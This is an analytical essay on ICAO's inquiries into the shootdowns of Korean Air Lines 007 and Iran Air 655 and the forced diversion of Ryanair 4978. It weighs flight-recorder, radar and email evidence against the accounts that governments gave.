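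The tapes' contents were more convincing evidence of authenticity than their physical condition. The data tape held about 27 hours of data, including earlier flights between Seoul, Anchorage and New York, and the team could compare the recorded headings at take-off and landing with the runway directions. A forger would have had to invent all of that too. When the crew used the radio, the voice tape recorded their words and the data tape separately recorded that a transmitter was on. Tokyo's air traffic control tape, which the Soviet Union had never held, contained some of the same calls.

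The Soviet military recordings were harder to check. ICAO aligned their timing with the aircraft's recorders by matching the pilot's words "launch" and "target is destroyed" to the explosion. This was sensible, but because ICAO created the match at that point, it is not evidence that the Soviet tapes were authentic. The American transcript of the interceptor pilots' radio calls was a better check because the US government had every reason to expose a false recording. The content of the Soviet tapes was also embarrassing to the country that supplied them, which makes forgery less likely.

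### Why the aircraft was off course

The flight data recorder stored the aircraft's magnetic heading throughout the flight. ICAO found that the heading stayed between 244.9 and 246.0 degrees, and the usual reading was 245.4 degrees.

An INS could not have produced this record. It steers by true north, whereas a compass points to magnetic north, and the angle between the two varies from place to place. Along Flight 007's path, the angle changed by more than 32 degrees, from 24 degrees east at Anchorage to more than 8 degrees west at Sakhalin. If an INS had been steering, the recorded magnetic heading would have shifted continuously as that angle changed. The record would also have shown a small turn at each waypoint. ICAO pointed out that these turns would have appeared even if the INS had been working from wrong information.

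This ruled out both the ten-degree error in the starting position and an INS malfunction, which South Korea had encouraged the team to consider. In February, Korean officials had given the investigators a description of a navigation failure on another Korean 747 and a newspaper clipping about a jet that had apparently got lost when two of its three systems malfunctioned. South Korea had reason to prefer a mechanical cause, because crew error could increase the airline's liability. But a fault in all three INS units was very unlikely, and no fault was likely to hold an aircraft on one compass heading for five hours.

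That left the first explanation from 1983, which the new evidence supported. The team also found two ways the mistake could have happened. After take-off, the crew used the autopilot's heading mode to fly towards Bethel. They may never have switched it to follow the INS, or they may have switched it too late. If the aircraft was more than 7.5 nautical miles from the programmed track and not approaching it, that autopilot stayed on the old heading even with the switch set to INS.

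The recorder stored no data from the INS, so the team could not tell which of these had happened. Sayle found the late switch more convincing. The airline required pilots to confirm their track with a ground beacon before engaging the INS, and the beacon at Anchorage was closed for maintenance that night. A careful captain might have waited for the beacon at Bethel, but by then the plane was already too far north. This is plausible, but nothing on the tapes confirms it.

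The same finding explains the false position reports that had made people suspicious. An INS displayed information even when it was not steering the aircraft. It indicated that the aircraft had passed each waypoint when the aircraft drew level with it, however far away to one side. The arrival times looked normal because the INS calculated them along the planned route. ICAO also calculated that the distance display would have revealed little at first. On a leg of 300 nautical miles, an aircraft 50 miles to one side is only about 4 miles further from the next waypoint than an aircraft on course, and one 100 miles to one side is 16 miles further.

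The crew still had several chances to notice the error. Their navigation procedures required them to check their position carefully at Bethel, and the INS was accurate to within 2 nautical miles per hour of flight. ICAO judged that being 12 miles off after 49 minutes should have alerted them. An indication on the cockpit panel that heading mode was active would have helped, but there was none. The investigators mentioned fatigue as a possibility. The captain had flown 80 hours in the previous month, against a limit of 90, and the crew had rested for less than 12 hours in Anchorage.

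Other crews had made similar mistakes. ICAO cited a flight in May 1983 that strayed 250 nautical miles with its autopilot in a heading mode, and a 747 that went about 60 miles off track that September. Sayle reported that almost 12% of the more than one hundred navigation errors involving an INS in NASA's files had this cause. The mistake was uncommon, but pilots had made it often enough that it could explain the deviation without a conspiracy.

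### What Soviet commanders knew

The evidence of why Soviet commanders had ordered the attack was on the military recordings, not the cockpit recorders. The military recordings added far more to what ICAO had known in 1983 than the cockpit tapes did.

At 17:27, the general in charge of the Sakhalin area was told that an aircraft provisionally identified as an RC-135 was heading his way. At 17:52, according to ICAO, someone asked whether the aircraft could be Soviet. An order to destroy it if it crossed the border came a minute later. At 18:08, the Su-15 pilot reported that he could see it from 4.5 to 5 kilometres away but could not tell its type in the dark. Someone suggested that four vapour trails would mean an RC-135, which was a poor test because a Boeing 747 also has four engines.

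An air defence officer said at 18:17 that the target might be a passenger aircraft. There was confusion about whether its lights were on, and someone confirmed the order to destroy it, saying, "If there are no lights it cannot be a passenger". At 18:18 the interceptor pilot reported that the target's navigation lights and flashing beacon were on. By that reasoning it could have been an airliner, but the command repeated the order at 18:22.

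Meanwhile, the airliner had climbed from 33,000 to 35,000 feet with permission from air traffic control. Soviet officers thought it was trying to escape. They also had little time, because it would soon cross the island and leave Soviet airspace. ICAO concluded that Soviet forces had not made exhaustive efforts to identify the aircraft, although some doubt about its identity apparently remained. It also found that they had not complied with its standards and recommended practices for interceptions. Russia's representative on the Council disagreed, saying that Soviet forces had taken all available measures and had no doubt that the aircraft was a military intruder. His claim that they had no doubt is hard to reconcile with the officer's remark at 18:17.

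The evidence also contradicted several Soviet claims from 1983. Moscow had said that the airliner flew without lights, and the Soviet representative had told the Council that the interceptors twice tried to contact it on 121.5 MHz, the emergency frequency. ICAO found that nobody had tried to call it on that or any other VHF or HF frequency. The interceptor pilot did flash his lights and fire his cannon, on orders from the ground. But he told the newspaper *Izvestia* in 1991 that he had fired armour-piercing rounds because his aircraft carried no tracers, so the airliner's crew would have struggled to see the shots at night. The crew showed no sign of noticing him. The voice tape recorded casual conversation and a friendly exchange with Flight 015, then a routine report that they had reached 35,000 feet, about three minutes before the missile exploded.

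The recordings also do not support the strongest American accusation, that the Soviet Union knowingly shot down an airliner. The commanders' working assumption was that the aircraft was an RC-135. *Revisiting Korean Airlines Flight 007* (Hughes, 1996) treated a later interview with the pilot as confirmation that the Soviets had known it was civilian. That interview, given more than a decade afterwards, is weaker evidence than the recording from the night, on which he said he could not identify the type. His count of the rounds fired had also changed, from more than 200 in the *Izvestia* interviews to 520. He may have suspected more than he told his controllers, but that would not show that they knew. The commanders do seem to have been reckless, because they considered the possibility that it was a passenger aircraft and attacked without resolving it.

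### The spy-flight theory

In 1983 the Soviet government said that American intelligence services had deliberately sent the airliner over Soviet bases. That would presumably have required at least the captain to know. ICAO's 1983 team discounted the idea, and ten years later the inquiry with the flight recorders found even less support for it. The aircraft never turned towards anything on the ground or away from a fighter, and the crew sounded relaxed and bored. They discussed currency exchange at the airport, and when an attendant offered the captain a meal, he was surprised that it was already time to eat. ICAO found no indication that they had held the heading deliberately.

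The voice recorder ran on a loop that kept only about the most recent half hour. The tape starts at 17:54, nearly five hours after take-off, and lasts less than 34 minutes, so it doesn't include what the crew said over Alaska or Kamchatka. The data tape shows how the autopilot flew the aircraft but not what anyone intended, and a crew could in principle have chosen a constant heading on purpose. The case against a spy flight therefore relies on combined evidence: a known type of mistake fits the whole track, the crew seemed unaware of any danger when a fighter was behind them, and there is no positive evidence of a mission.

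A weaker version of the theory, which ICAO was less able to test, is that American personnel noticed the airliner going astray and failed to warn it. The United States told the team that personnel at its military radars in Alaska had not been aware of the deviation in real time. The report attributes this statement to American representatives without confirming it. In 1985 it was alleged that an Anchorage recording contained the phrase "persons should warn them". The Federal Bureau of Investigation examined the nearly inaudible segment but could not reach a decision about it. ICAO noted that by 1993 it could obtain only a copy of the recording.

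### What stayed unknown

The radar evidence was too poor for ICAO to establish whether the airliner was inside Soviet airspace when the missile hit. Soviet operators plotted its position only every minute or two, and not very accurately. According to ICAO, their plot showed it covering about 14 nautical miles between 18:25 and 18:26, while the flight data indicated about 7. The Japanese radar plot gave times only at its beginning and end, and the aircraft changed speed, height and direction in between.

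The flight data could not fill this gap. The team computed the aircraft's path from its heading, speed and the estimated winds. The path matched the known radar track only after the team adjusted the recorded heading by 2.2 degrees and the airspeed by 2 knots. ICAO judged both corrections to be within the instruments' tolerances, but over more than five hours of flight, a one-degree change in heading moves the end point by roughly 40 nautical miles. The method was accurate enough to explain how the aircraft had reached Sakhalin, but far too imprecise to show which side of a border it was on.

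Several other gaps depended on what governments had kept or were willing to provide. Russia had no recordings available of the communications between ground controllers and the fighters over Kamchatka, so the failed interception there remained poorly documented. The team asked the United States for the RC-135's movements from its flight plan or mission report. According to ICAO, American representatives answered that they knew of no remaining information from the aircraft itself and that no recorded data from its monitoring equipment was available. The team could not meet the Su-15 pilot either, so it relied on the *Izvestia* interviews. It could not determine his distance from the airliner or his position relative to it when he flashed his lights and fired his cannon.

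In 1993, South Korea and the United States each supplied another copy of the flight plan, and all three copies differed. An airline dispatcher had written some of the notes on them before departure, and office staff had added most of the others after losing contact with the aircraft. ICAO concluded that none of the copies exactly matched the one the crew had taken.

### ICAO's powers or Moscow's politics

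ICAO had no more power to demand evidence in 1993 than it had in 1983. In December 1983 the Council called on all parties to hand over everything they had "without reservation". The Soviet Union had the recorders by then but did not produce them. In December 1992 the Council asked for the original tapes, and Russia delivered them three weeks later.

The sequence of events in Moscow explains the difference. Yeltsin released the cockpit transcripts in October 1992, two months before the Council acted, and his government promised the original tapes to the other three governments at their Moscow meeting. The new Russian leadership had much less reason to protect the reputation of the Soviet military command, and it stood to gain from better relations with South Korea and the United States. According to the minutes published by ICAO, France's representative gave the Council more credit, thanking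 Russia for releasing the recorders in accordance with the resolutions of 1983. Those resolutions had produced nothing for nine years, although they did leave an unanswered request on the record, which gave Russia an existing channel for the handover.

ICAO's contribution was to make the evidence credible. If Russia had published the tapes itself, many people would have doubted them because of the Soviet government's false statements in 1983. An analysis by the United States or South Korea would have been suspected of favoring the other side. ICAO was able to bring the originals to a French laboratory, let all four governments watch, and check the Russian tapes against Japanese and American records. As a result, the remaining disputes were mostly about blame and gaps in the record, even though the Council chose not to endorse the report's conclusions. But ICAO could not verify governments'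 claims that other evidence no longer existed. It could not search Russian archives for the Kamchatka recordings or check the American answer about the RC-135.

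## Iran Air 655: an inquiry into a warship's decision to fire

The United States admitted on 3 July 1988 that one of its warships had shot down Flight 655 that day, so ICAO's investigators knew from the start who had fired. To find out why, they had to study decisions that naval officers had made within a few minutes, during a gun battle, on a ship the investigators had no right to board.

ICAO's team finished its report on 7 November 1988. Iran and the United States both quoted it at length when Iran later sued the United States. The American objections appear in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (2000), and the Islamic Republic of Iran's *Memorial* (1990) sets out its case. The two governments agreed on most of the times and positions but disagreed about nearly everything else.

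### Seven minutes in the air

Airliners and military aircraft shared the airport at Bandar Abbas. Flight 655 was due to leave for Dubai at 06:20 UTC (09:50 in Iran) and took off at 06:47 with 274 passengers and 16 crew. It was to follow airway A59, a corridor 20 nautical miles wide, and controllers had cleared it to climb to 14,000 feet. Its transponder, which answers radar signals with a code, was sending 6760 in Mode III, the mode that civil aircraft use.

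The Vincennes was near the airliner's route with two frigates, the USS Elmer Montgomery and the USS Sides. At 06:43 the Vincennes and the Montgomery had opened fire on small Iranian gunboats. According to the United States, the boats had shot at the cruiser's helicopter and then turned towards the ships at high speed. Iran said that the helicopter had intruded into its waters and that the Vincennes had gone after the boats. The fight continued throughout the airliner's flight. When one of the cruiser's guns failed, the captain, Will Rogers, turned the ship so sharply that books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre, where the crew tracked ships and aircraft.

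The Vincennes detected the airliner just after take-off, 47 nautical miles away, and the crew labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". They soon decided it was an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship sent its first radio challenge at 06:49:39. At about 06:51, when the airliner was passing 7,000 feet, Rogers told his regional command that he intended to fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. The command agreed but told him to warn it again first. Around the same time one of his officers called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

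Rogers let the aircraft come closer than 20 miles while the challenges continued. At 06:54:00 the airliner's crew reported to Bandar Abbas that they were leaving 12,000 feet. Rogers ordered his crew to fire at 06:54:05, less than four minutes after he first learned of the aircraft. The airliner's crew signed off with "thank you, good day" at 06:54:11. The ship launched two missiles at 06:54:22, and they hit at 06:54:43, when the airliner was at about 13,500 feet and eight to ten nautical miles away.

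### What each government supplied

The UN Security Council welcomed both governments' announcements that they would cooperate with ICAO, according to *Security Council expresses 'deep distress' at downing of Iranian civilian plane*. Five experts of different nationalities from ICAO's Secretariat worked on the case from 29 July to 28 September and travelled to the Middle East, London and Washington.

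In Iran, the team visited the civil aviation authority and the area control centre in Tehran, Iran Air's headquarters, and the tower, approach control unit and airline office at Bandar Abbas. Iran also answered the team's requests for information, and ICAO published transcripts of the crew's conversations with controllers. But searchers never found the flight recorders, and Iran attributed this to strong currents.

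American officials fully briefed the team at the Pentagon. The commander of US forces in the Gulf and his staff also briefed the investigators, who toured the Vincennes. ICAO's President and Secretary General separately visited an engineering centre in New Jersey to learn about Aegis, the cruiser's radar and weapons system.

The United States' most important contribution to ICAO's inquiry was the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty led that investigation. His team reached Bahrain two days after the shootdown, took testimony from the crews and inspected the ships. With the data Aegis had recorded, it could also reconstruct events aboard the Vincennes second by second. Fogarty signed his report on 28 July, the day before ICAO's team began work, and ICAO attached the declassified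 version to its own report as an appendix.

ICAO's team probably never interviewed the cruiser's crew or examined the original Aegis recordings. The American filing to the International Court of Justice lists the briefings and the tour but mentions neither interviews nor original tapes. The United States was trying to persuade the court that ICAO's findings were independent, so it had good reason to mention such access if it had granted it. It told the court that ICAO had "essentially the same information" as Fogarty's team and could judge its value for itself. That claim is hard to accept, because Iran's *Memorial* counted hundreds of deletions in the version of Fogarty's report that ICAO received, including five paragraphs next to a passage about another ship identifying the airliner as commercial. Even where ICAO could read Fogarty's summary of a witness's testimony, it could not ask the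 witness questions that Fogarty had missed.

Neither government disputed that ICAO had relied on the Fogarty report. The United States said in its filing that ICAO's team had given the report "considerable weight". Iran complained that ICAO had taken its chronology, its account of the sea battle and its reasons for the misidentification largely from Fogarty, often without saying so. Iran concluded that ICAO had been unable to corroborate most of this material.

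ICAO had independent evidence about the flight from controllers and the airline, but it depended on the US Navy for evidence of what happened inside the combat information centre. In 1993 ICAO could check the Russian tapes of Flight 007 against Japanese and American recordings, but nobody outside the United States had a second record of what Rogers's crew had seen and told him. The best reason to trust the Aegis data is that the United States published conclusions from it that contradicted the Pentagon's first account.

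### The climb and the transponder

ICAO reported that the cruiser's Aegis system had recorded a normal climb for an Airbus A300. But some of the crew told Captain Rogers that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, as an attacking fighter might. ICAO concluded that several operators had misread their displays. The large screens in the combat information centre showed an aircraft's speed and course but not its altitude, which the crew had to read from smaller consoles.

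Fogarty's report suggested that some of the crew, under stress, had unconsciously made the data fit the attack they expected, which it called "scenario fulfilment". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the report for the U.S. Department of Defense. He called the crew's belief that the aircraft was descending "by far the most puzzling mistake" and wrote that the inquiry had not satisfactorily reconciled it with the recorded data. The officer responsible first reported a descent only 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire. Three others on watch supported him, but perhaps not independently. Crowe thought the false altitude was unlikely to have been decisive, given everything else Rogers had heard.

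Iran's *Memorial* called the psychological theory "simply not credible" and rejected the idea that the crew had misread anything. Iran's lawyers pointed out that the crew had quoted a rising altitude and a speed of about 350 knots in the ship's radio challenges. So at least some of the crew had read the displays correctly. But this is weak evidence that Rogers knew the true altitude, because he was directing a sea battle and relying on what others told him.

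Early in the flight, at least one operator also mistook another transponder reply for the airliner's. The reply was in Mode II, which only military aircraft use, and had a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. ICAO called it "unrelated" to the airliner. Fogarty had already established from the Aegis data that Flight 655 sent the code 6760 throughout and never replied in Mode II. According to Crowe, the operator had set his equipment to the range of Bandar Abbas when the airliner took off. The range setting did not follow the aircraft, and atmospheric conditions that day could have carried signals unusually far, so the equipment may have picked up another aircraft near the airport.

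ICAO separated the reasons for the first suspicion from the reasons it persisted. The crew initially suspected a hostile aircraft for these reasons:

- It had taken off from a joint civil and military airport.
- Intelligence reports said that Iran had moved F-14s there and might attack.
- Iran might send aircraft to support its gunboats.
- The crew had linked the Mode II reply to it.
- They could not match it to the scheduled departure of a civil flight.

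After that, the F-14 label became a reason to keep treating the aircraft as hostile. ICAO also cited the unanswered challenges, the false reports of a descent, and a course straight towards the ships. The crew had also detected none of the weather radar and radio altimeter signals they would have expected from an airliner.

The cruiser carried a timetable of civil flights, and an officer consulted it about a minute after the ship detected the aircraft. The United States said the flight did not match the timetable because it was 27 minutes late. Iran replied that the scheduled time of 06:20 was for leaving the terminal, with take-off normally 10 or 15 minutes later, and that no other airliner was due to fly from Bandar Abbas across the Gulf early that morning. ICAO sided with the United States, judging the timetable to be of limited use without flight plans or progress reports. That is reasonable,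 since the timetable alone could not identify the aircraft for certain. But it did show that an airliner was due and had not yet passed, which should have made the crew slower to assume that the aircraft was a fighter.

### Eleven challenges

The American ships sent eleven challenges in about four minutes. Seven were on 243 MHz, a military distress frequency that the airliner's radios could not receive. According to the Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Airbus A300B2-203 EP-IBU, Sunday 3 July 1988*, the Vincennes addressed these to an "Iranian aircraft", an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14". The other four were on 121.5 MHz, the civil distress frequency. Three came from the Vincennes and one from the Sides, as UPI (1988) reported from ICAO's published summary.

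Iran Air had told its crews in 1986 to monitor 121.5 MHz at all times over the Gulf, and ICAO concluded that this crew knew of the instruction. The airliner had two radios, so the crew could have listened on one while talking to controllers on the other. ICAO could not establish whether they did without the cockpit voice recorder, which might have shown this. In the summary quoted by UPI, ICAO said the crew might not have been listening early in the flight or might not have realised that the ships were calling them.

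A pilot who was listening would have struggled to recognise that most of the challenges were meant for him. Some gave the aircraft's speed over the ground, which differs from the airspeed shown on pilots' instruments, and some gave coordinates that were hard to work out quickly. Others gave a bearing and range from a ship that the pilots could not see. ICAO found that only the last of the four gave the crew enough detail to know it was for them. Fogarty had also concluded that American challenges did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

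The two governments timed this last challenge differently. The United States, citing ICAO's report, put it at 06:53:25, which would have given the airliner's crew 40 seconds to respond before Rogers gave the order to fire. Iran put it 39 seconds before the missiles hit, which would be one second before the order and too late to make any difference. Iran cited no source for its figure, so the American time is more credible. Even so, 40 seconds gave the crew little time to hear an unexpected message, understand it and answer, and they spent five of those seconds talking to Bandar Abbas.

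Iran also doubted that the ships had sent any challenges on the civil frequency. The tower at Bandar Abbas had heard none. Iran said that controllers in Abu Dhabi and Oman, and two of the three allied warships nearby, had not heard any either. The records of a British warship, HMS Beaver, supported the American records, so ICAO accepted that the ships had sent the challenges. The British records are good evidence, although they came from an ally of the United States.

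### Warships and civil controllers

Starting before take-off, air traffic controllers discussed Flight 655 by name in English on open radio channels, including its route, altitude and transponder code. Anyone listening would have had little doubt about the aircraft's identity. ICAO found that American warships could not listen to these channels, because the only civil frequency they were equipped to receive was 121.5 MHz.

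Iran's *Memorial* called this finding "extraordinary", since the Fogarty report mentioned a limited number of suitable radios on American ships. If Iran read that passage correctly, ICAO had contradicted its own appendix. Iran also noticed that Fogarty knew the details of the airliner's radio calls. When a Senate committee asked him in September 1988 how the United States had learned them, he said he could discuss this only in closed session. Iran inferred that the warships must have heard the calls live. The details could equally have come from intelligence recordings that analysts examined later, so Fogarty's answer does not show what Rogers knew, though it suggests that the United States had evidence about the flight that it was unwilling to discuss in public while ICAO's investigators were still working.

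The lack of radios would have mattered less if naval officers and civil controllers had been in contact, but ICAO found no coordination between them. Naval commanders positioned their ships without considering airways or airport approaches, and the ships then challenged airliners during take-off and landing. On 8 June 1988, a warship told a British Airways 747 about to land at Dubai to change course, and the Dubai controllers had to overrule the instruction. Pilots sometimes thought that challenges to other aircraft were meant for them. In the month before the shootdown, American ships had challenged 150 unidentified aircraft in the Gulf. About 83% proved to be Iranian military aircraft, so crews had come to expect one.

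The United States had issued notices to pilots in 1984 and 1987 to reduce the danger. The second asked them to monitor the distress frequencies, stay clear of warships and be ready to identify themselves. ICAO found that the United States had not issued the notices in the way ICAO's rules required. Iran's military could also warn civil controllers of dangerous military activity by issuing a "red alert", but it did not issue one that morning. ICAO noted that these alerts had sometimes led aircraft to return after take-off. The airliner's crew probably did not know about the sea battle below their route.

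ICAO's report ended with eight safety recommendations, the first seven of which called for action by military forces whose activities could endanger civil aircraft. The Air Navigation Commission reviewed the recommendations in early 1989 and concluded that existing procedures were adequate if states applied them properly. It proposed turning one recommended practice into a standard. Under that practice, anyone planning dangerous activities in airspace managed by another country's controllers should first arrange them through the air traffic authority of the state where the planners are based.

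This would help with planned exercises, but it would have helped less in a gun battle that started at short notice. For that, a ship needs a direct link to the local controllers, which would have been difficult to set up because the United States had no diplomatic relations with Iran.

### The Pentagon's first account and Fogarty's corrections

In the days after the shootdown, officials in Washington described the flight as much more threatening than investigators later found. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing* contrasted the Navy's first claims with ICAO's findings, but Fogarty had already corrected most of those claims.

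| Question | First American account, July 1988 | Fogarty report, with Crowe's review | ICAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it descending? | Yes, from 9,000 to 7,000 feet | No, it was climbing | No, it was climbing normally |
| Did its transponder send a military signal? | Yes, Mode II | No, only civil code 6760 | No, the Mode II reply was unrelated |
| Was it inside the air corridor? | No, 4 or 5 miles outside | Yes, 3 or 4 miles from the centre line | Yes |
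| Did it ignore clear warnings? | It ignored seven | It did not answer, but the challenges were ambiguous | It could not receive seven of eleven, and only one was clearly for it |
| Who was at fault? | The ship acted in self-defence | No American was culpable, and Iran shared or bore most of the responsibility | No finding |

In July, Crowe had said that the airliner was flying at 450 knots outside the corridor, but in August he endorsed a report that put it inside the corridor at about 380 knots. A Pentagon spokesman had insisted that the Mode II signal could not have come from Bandar Abbas, but Crowe later said it might have come from another aircraft in that area.

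By the time ICAO reported in November, the basic facts of the flight were no longer seriously disputed, and its findings mostly confirmed what the Navy had conceded. ICAO went further than the Navy on how naval operations affected civil aviation and on the notices to pilots. It did not repeat Fogarty's opinion that Rogers had acted prudently, or Crowe's view that Iran bore the main responsibility.

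### Facts without fault

Iran argued that the inquiry had avoided the question of responsibility. ICAO had described the naval forces in the Gulf as a "protective presence", the American explanation for being there, without saying that Iran disputed it. It had analysed the wording of the challenges but not whether warships had any right to challenge an airliner in Iranian airspace. It also had not judged whether the United States had followed the practices it was now recommending. After the Council's decision on the case in March 1989, Iran's representative, Mahmoud Hajighasemali, said that it was "only paving the way" for more such violence.

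The American representative called the same decision "balanced", according to the Los Angeles Times. The United States later described the report as an objective investigation by independent experts, and told the court that Iran disliked it because it confirmed much of what Fogarty had found. It also pointed out that Iran could have held its own inquiry for ICAO to compare with Fogarty's, but had not. This is a good point about the sea battle, because Iran had sent the gunboats and its account of why they were there could have helped ICAO test the American one.

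The Council had asked for facts and technical aspects, and ICAO kept to them when it stated the cause. It said that the cruiser's crew had perceived the aircraft as military and hostile, and that two missiles had destroyed it. ICAO did not judge whether the mistake was reasonable. It also published the ship's coordinates at the time of the launch without judging whether the ship had a right to be there. The United States admitted to the court that the Vincennes had entered waters that Iran claimed as territorial, and said that it had done so in self-defence.

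The narrow mandate protected the United States from a finding of fault, but it also meant that ICAO could not support the Navy's claim that nobody aboard the warship had been culpable. Iran was right that ICAO had avoided the question of responsibility, but less convincing when it suggested that the report simply repeated the American defence. Iran's own lawyers used ICAO's findings on the aircraft's climb, the radio challenges and the lack of coordination against the United States.

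The mandate does not explain every omission. How different crews interpreted the same aircraft was a technical question, and ICAO could have compared Rogers's crew with that of the Sides. According to ICAO's chronology, several operators on the Sides thought that the aircraft was a commercial flight, and at about 06:53 the ship's commander, David Carlson, decided that it was no threat to his ship. His crew had an easier task than Rogers's because it was not fighting gunboats. But ICAO's explanation of the misidentification does not cover why one ship recognised the airliner as harmless and another fired on it, or whether Carlson's assessment could have reached Rogers in time. In 1989 Carlson wrote in a naval magazine that the Vincennes had seemed "consistently aggressive" in the month before the shootdown. The United States dismissed this as one officer's opinion. ICAO could have tested that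 impression in 1988 by interviewing officers from all three ships.

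## Ryanair 4978: checking a government's account against outside records

ICAO had to rely on the US Navy to learn what had happened inside the Vincennes. In the Ryanair case, it relied on Belarus for much of what had happened inside Minsk's air traffic control centre, but some of the evidence was held outside Belarus. The bomb threat had gone through an email provider in Switzerland to airports in several countries, and controllers in Ukraine and Lithuania had spoken to their colleagues in Minsk during the flight. ICAO could check the Belarusian account against records of these emails and conversations. A year after the diversion, it also interviewed the controller who had passed the threat to the pilots.

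### The diversion

The Boeing 737 took off from Athens at 07:29 with 126 passengers, including four infants. (All times are in UTC, three hours behind Minsk.) Its route to Vilnius crossed Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and then part of Belarus. The crew first called the Minsk control centre at 09:28:58, just before entering Belarusian airspace. At 09:30:49 the controller told them that "special services" had information about a bomb on board that could go off over Vilnius. Less than a minute later, he recommended landing at Minsk for security reasons.

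The pilots spent the next quarter of an hour trying to find out how serious the threat was. They asked where the warning had come from, and the controller replied that airport security staff had received an email that had also gone to several other airports. They also asked for a way to talk to their airline. Under the procedures of Ryanair's Polish subsidiary, its operations centre assesses a threat and gives the crew a colour code. Green means no credible threat, amber means the credibility is uncertain, and red means the threat is credible and the captain should land at the nearest suitable airport, as directed by air traffic control or the national authorities.

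The crew could not reach the operations centre. The only company frequency in their flight plan belonged to a ground-handling firm in Vilnius, whose radio had a range of 20 to 30 nautical miles. They asked the Minsk controller for another frequency and got the same one.

At 09:44:52 the pilots asked the controller for the colour code. He answered 17 seconds later: "they say code is red". By then the aircraft was about four minutes from Lithuanian airspace. The pilots circled while they considered what to do, and at 09:47:12 they declared an emergency and said they would divert to Minsk.

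When the captain announced the diversion, a passenger stood up and shouted that he was wanted in Minsk and would be killed there. The aircraft landed at 10:15. An interior ministry officer identified Protasevich in the terminal using a photograph a colleague had sent to his phone. Nobody found a bomb, and the aircraft left for Vilnius at 17:48 with 121 passengers.

Belarusian officials told ICAO that the five missing passengers had all asked to stay and had crossed the border on their own initiative, without an escort. That cannot be true of all five, because Belarus also told ICAO that its officers had detained one of them, Protasevich.

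### The investigators and their sources

The President of ICAO's Council told the UN Security Council in October 2022 that the team had seven members, all ICAO staff (United Nations, *Belarus Improperly Diverted Passenger Flight, Endangered Lives*). The team received documents, recordings and transcripts from twelve states, including Belarus, Lithuania, Poland, Ukraine and the United States. Eurocontrol, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, the Interstate Aviation Committee and two manufacturers also supplied material.

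The investigators began with online interviews. They then visited Poland on 4–6 August 2021, Lithuania on 9–11 August and Belarus on 23–26 August. They interviewed the flight crew in person. In Minsk, they questioned airport, police and air traffic control staff and noted which security cameras would have filmed the passengers. From this they built a timeline of the day, which is most useful where ICAO could compare what Belarusian officials said with a record made in another country.

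### Which email came first

The Belarusian account starts with an email in English from "Hamas soldiers". According to Belarus, it reached the public mailbox of Minsk airport at 09:25:16. The email threatened to blow up flight FR4978 over Vilnius unless Israel ceased fire in Gaza and the European Union stopped supporting Israel. A ceasefire had taken effect two days earlier. The secretaries who handled the mailbox were off because it was a Sunday, but the airport's security software flagged the message and an IT manager working from home saw the alert. At 09:27 he telephoned the airport's head of security, who telephoned the control centre at 09:28.

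Lithuania obtained the sender's records from Switzerland through a request for legal assistance and passed the information to ICAO. The records showed six separate emails, to the airports of Vilnius, Athens, Sofia, Bucharest, Kyiv and Minsk. The only one to Minsk was sent at 09:56:45, about 26 minutes after the controller had warned the crew. By then the aircraft was already descending towards Minsk. If the Swiss records are complete, an email to Minsk airport cannot have prompted the warning.

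| Time (UTC) | Event | Evidence for the time |
|---|---|---|
| About 07:10 | The supervisor tells the controller of a bomb on a Ryanair flight | Controller's testimony, June 2022 |
| 07:29 | Take-off from Athens | Flight timeline |
| 09:25:12 | The first threat email leaves for Vilnius | Swiss records |
| 09:25:16 | The same threat reaches Minsk airport | Belarusian screenshot |
| 09:26:57 | Minsk gives the flight its own radio channel | Ukrainian transcript |
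| 09:28 | The airport telephones the control centre | Belarusian statements, without phone records |
| 09:30:49 | The controller warns the crew | Radio transcript |
| 09:47:12 | The crew declares an emergency | Radio transcript |
| 09:56:45 | The only recorded email to Minsk leaves | Swiss records |

Belarus showed ICAO a screenshot of the 09:25 email. The time shown matches, to the second, the time Lithuania gave for the email's delivery in Vilnius, and ICAO did not explain the match. A hidden copy of the Vilnius message might account for it, but the Swiss records contained no trace of one. The original email file could have helped settle the question, because its metadata would normally show when and how the email arrived.

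The Swiss records did not identify the sender. Someone had opened the free account on 14 May, nine days before the flight, without giving a name or address. Login recording was switched off for the account, and the provider could not read the encrypted messages.

Two other records also conflict with the Belarusian account, and neither depends on the email provider or on what the controller said later.

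Ukraine's transcript of calls between the L'viv and Minsk control centres shows that at 09:26:57 Minsk asked L'viv to send the Ryanair flight to a separate radio channel, "only for him for the time being". By Belarus's own timeline, the control centre was not told about a bomb until a minute later. Air traffic control staff in Minsk told ICAO that they had been checking the channel's range. The controller later said that the range was already known and that no rule provided for such a check. ICAO could not establish the reason for the request. It would be a remarkable coincidence if a routine test happened to involve only this aircraft so soon before the reported bomb threat.

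The other is the controller's statement to the pilots, at about 09:34, that the email had gone to several airports. This was true, but it is hard to see how anyone in Minsk could have known. The email did not mention other airports, and the sender had written to each one separately. Staff in Vilnius found their copy the next morning, staff in Sofia read theirs on 25 May, and staff in Bucharest confirmed theirs only in June. The email to Athens was never delivered. Whoever gave the controller this information either guessed correctly or knew what the sender was doing.

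### Whether officials acted as if there were a bomb

ICAO also checked the response in Minsk against ICAO standards and Belarusian rules. The control centre should have declared an alert when it learned of the threat, at 09:28 by Belarus's account. It waited until the crew had decided to divert, and it never sent the standard alert message to neighbouring centres. The aircraft was still flying towards Vilnius, where the bomb was supposed to explode, when Minsk's supervisor first mentioned a possible bomb to controllers there at 09:39. The supervisor did so in passing, while asking for a Ryanair radio frequency.

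Belarusian rules also required controllers to inform the airline. ICAO received no evidence that anyone had tried, although the flight plan contained a telephone number for Ryanair's operations centre. When the pilots asked after landing whether the company knew, a ground controller said it did, but ICAO could not confirm this. The airline's operations staff called Minsk at least twelve times between 10:01 and 12:17. They asked for a copy of the email on many of those calls but did not get one.

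ICAO thought the aircraft would probably not have landed in Minsk if the pilots had reached their company, because the operations centre had not seen the email and would have had little basis for a red code. Ryanair assessed the threat afterwards and concluded that the code would not have been red.

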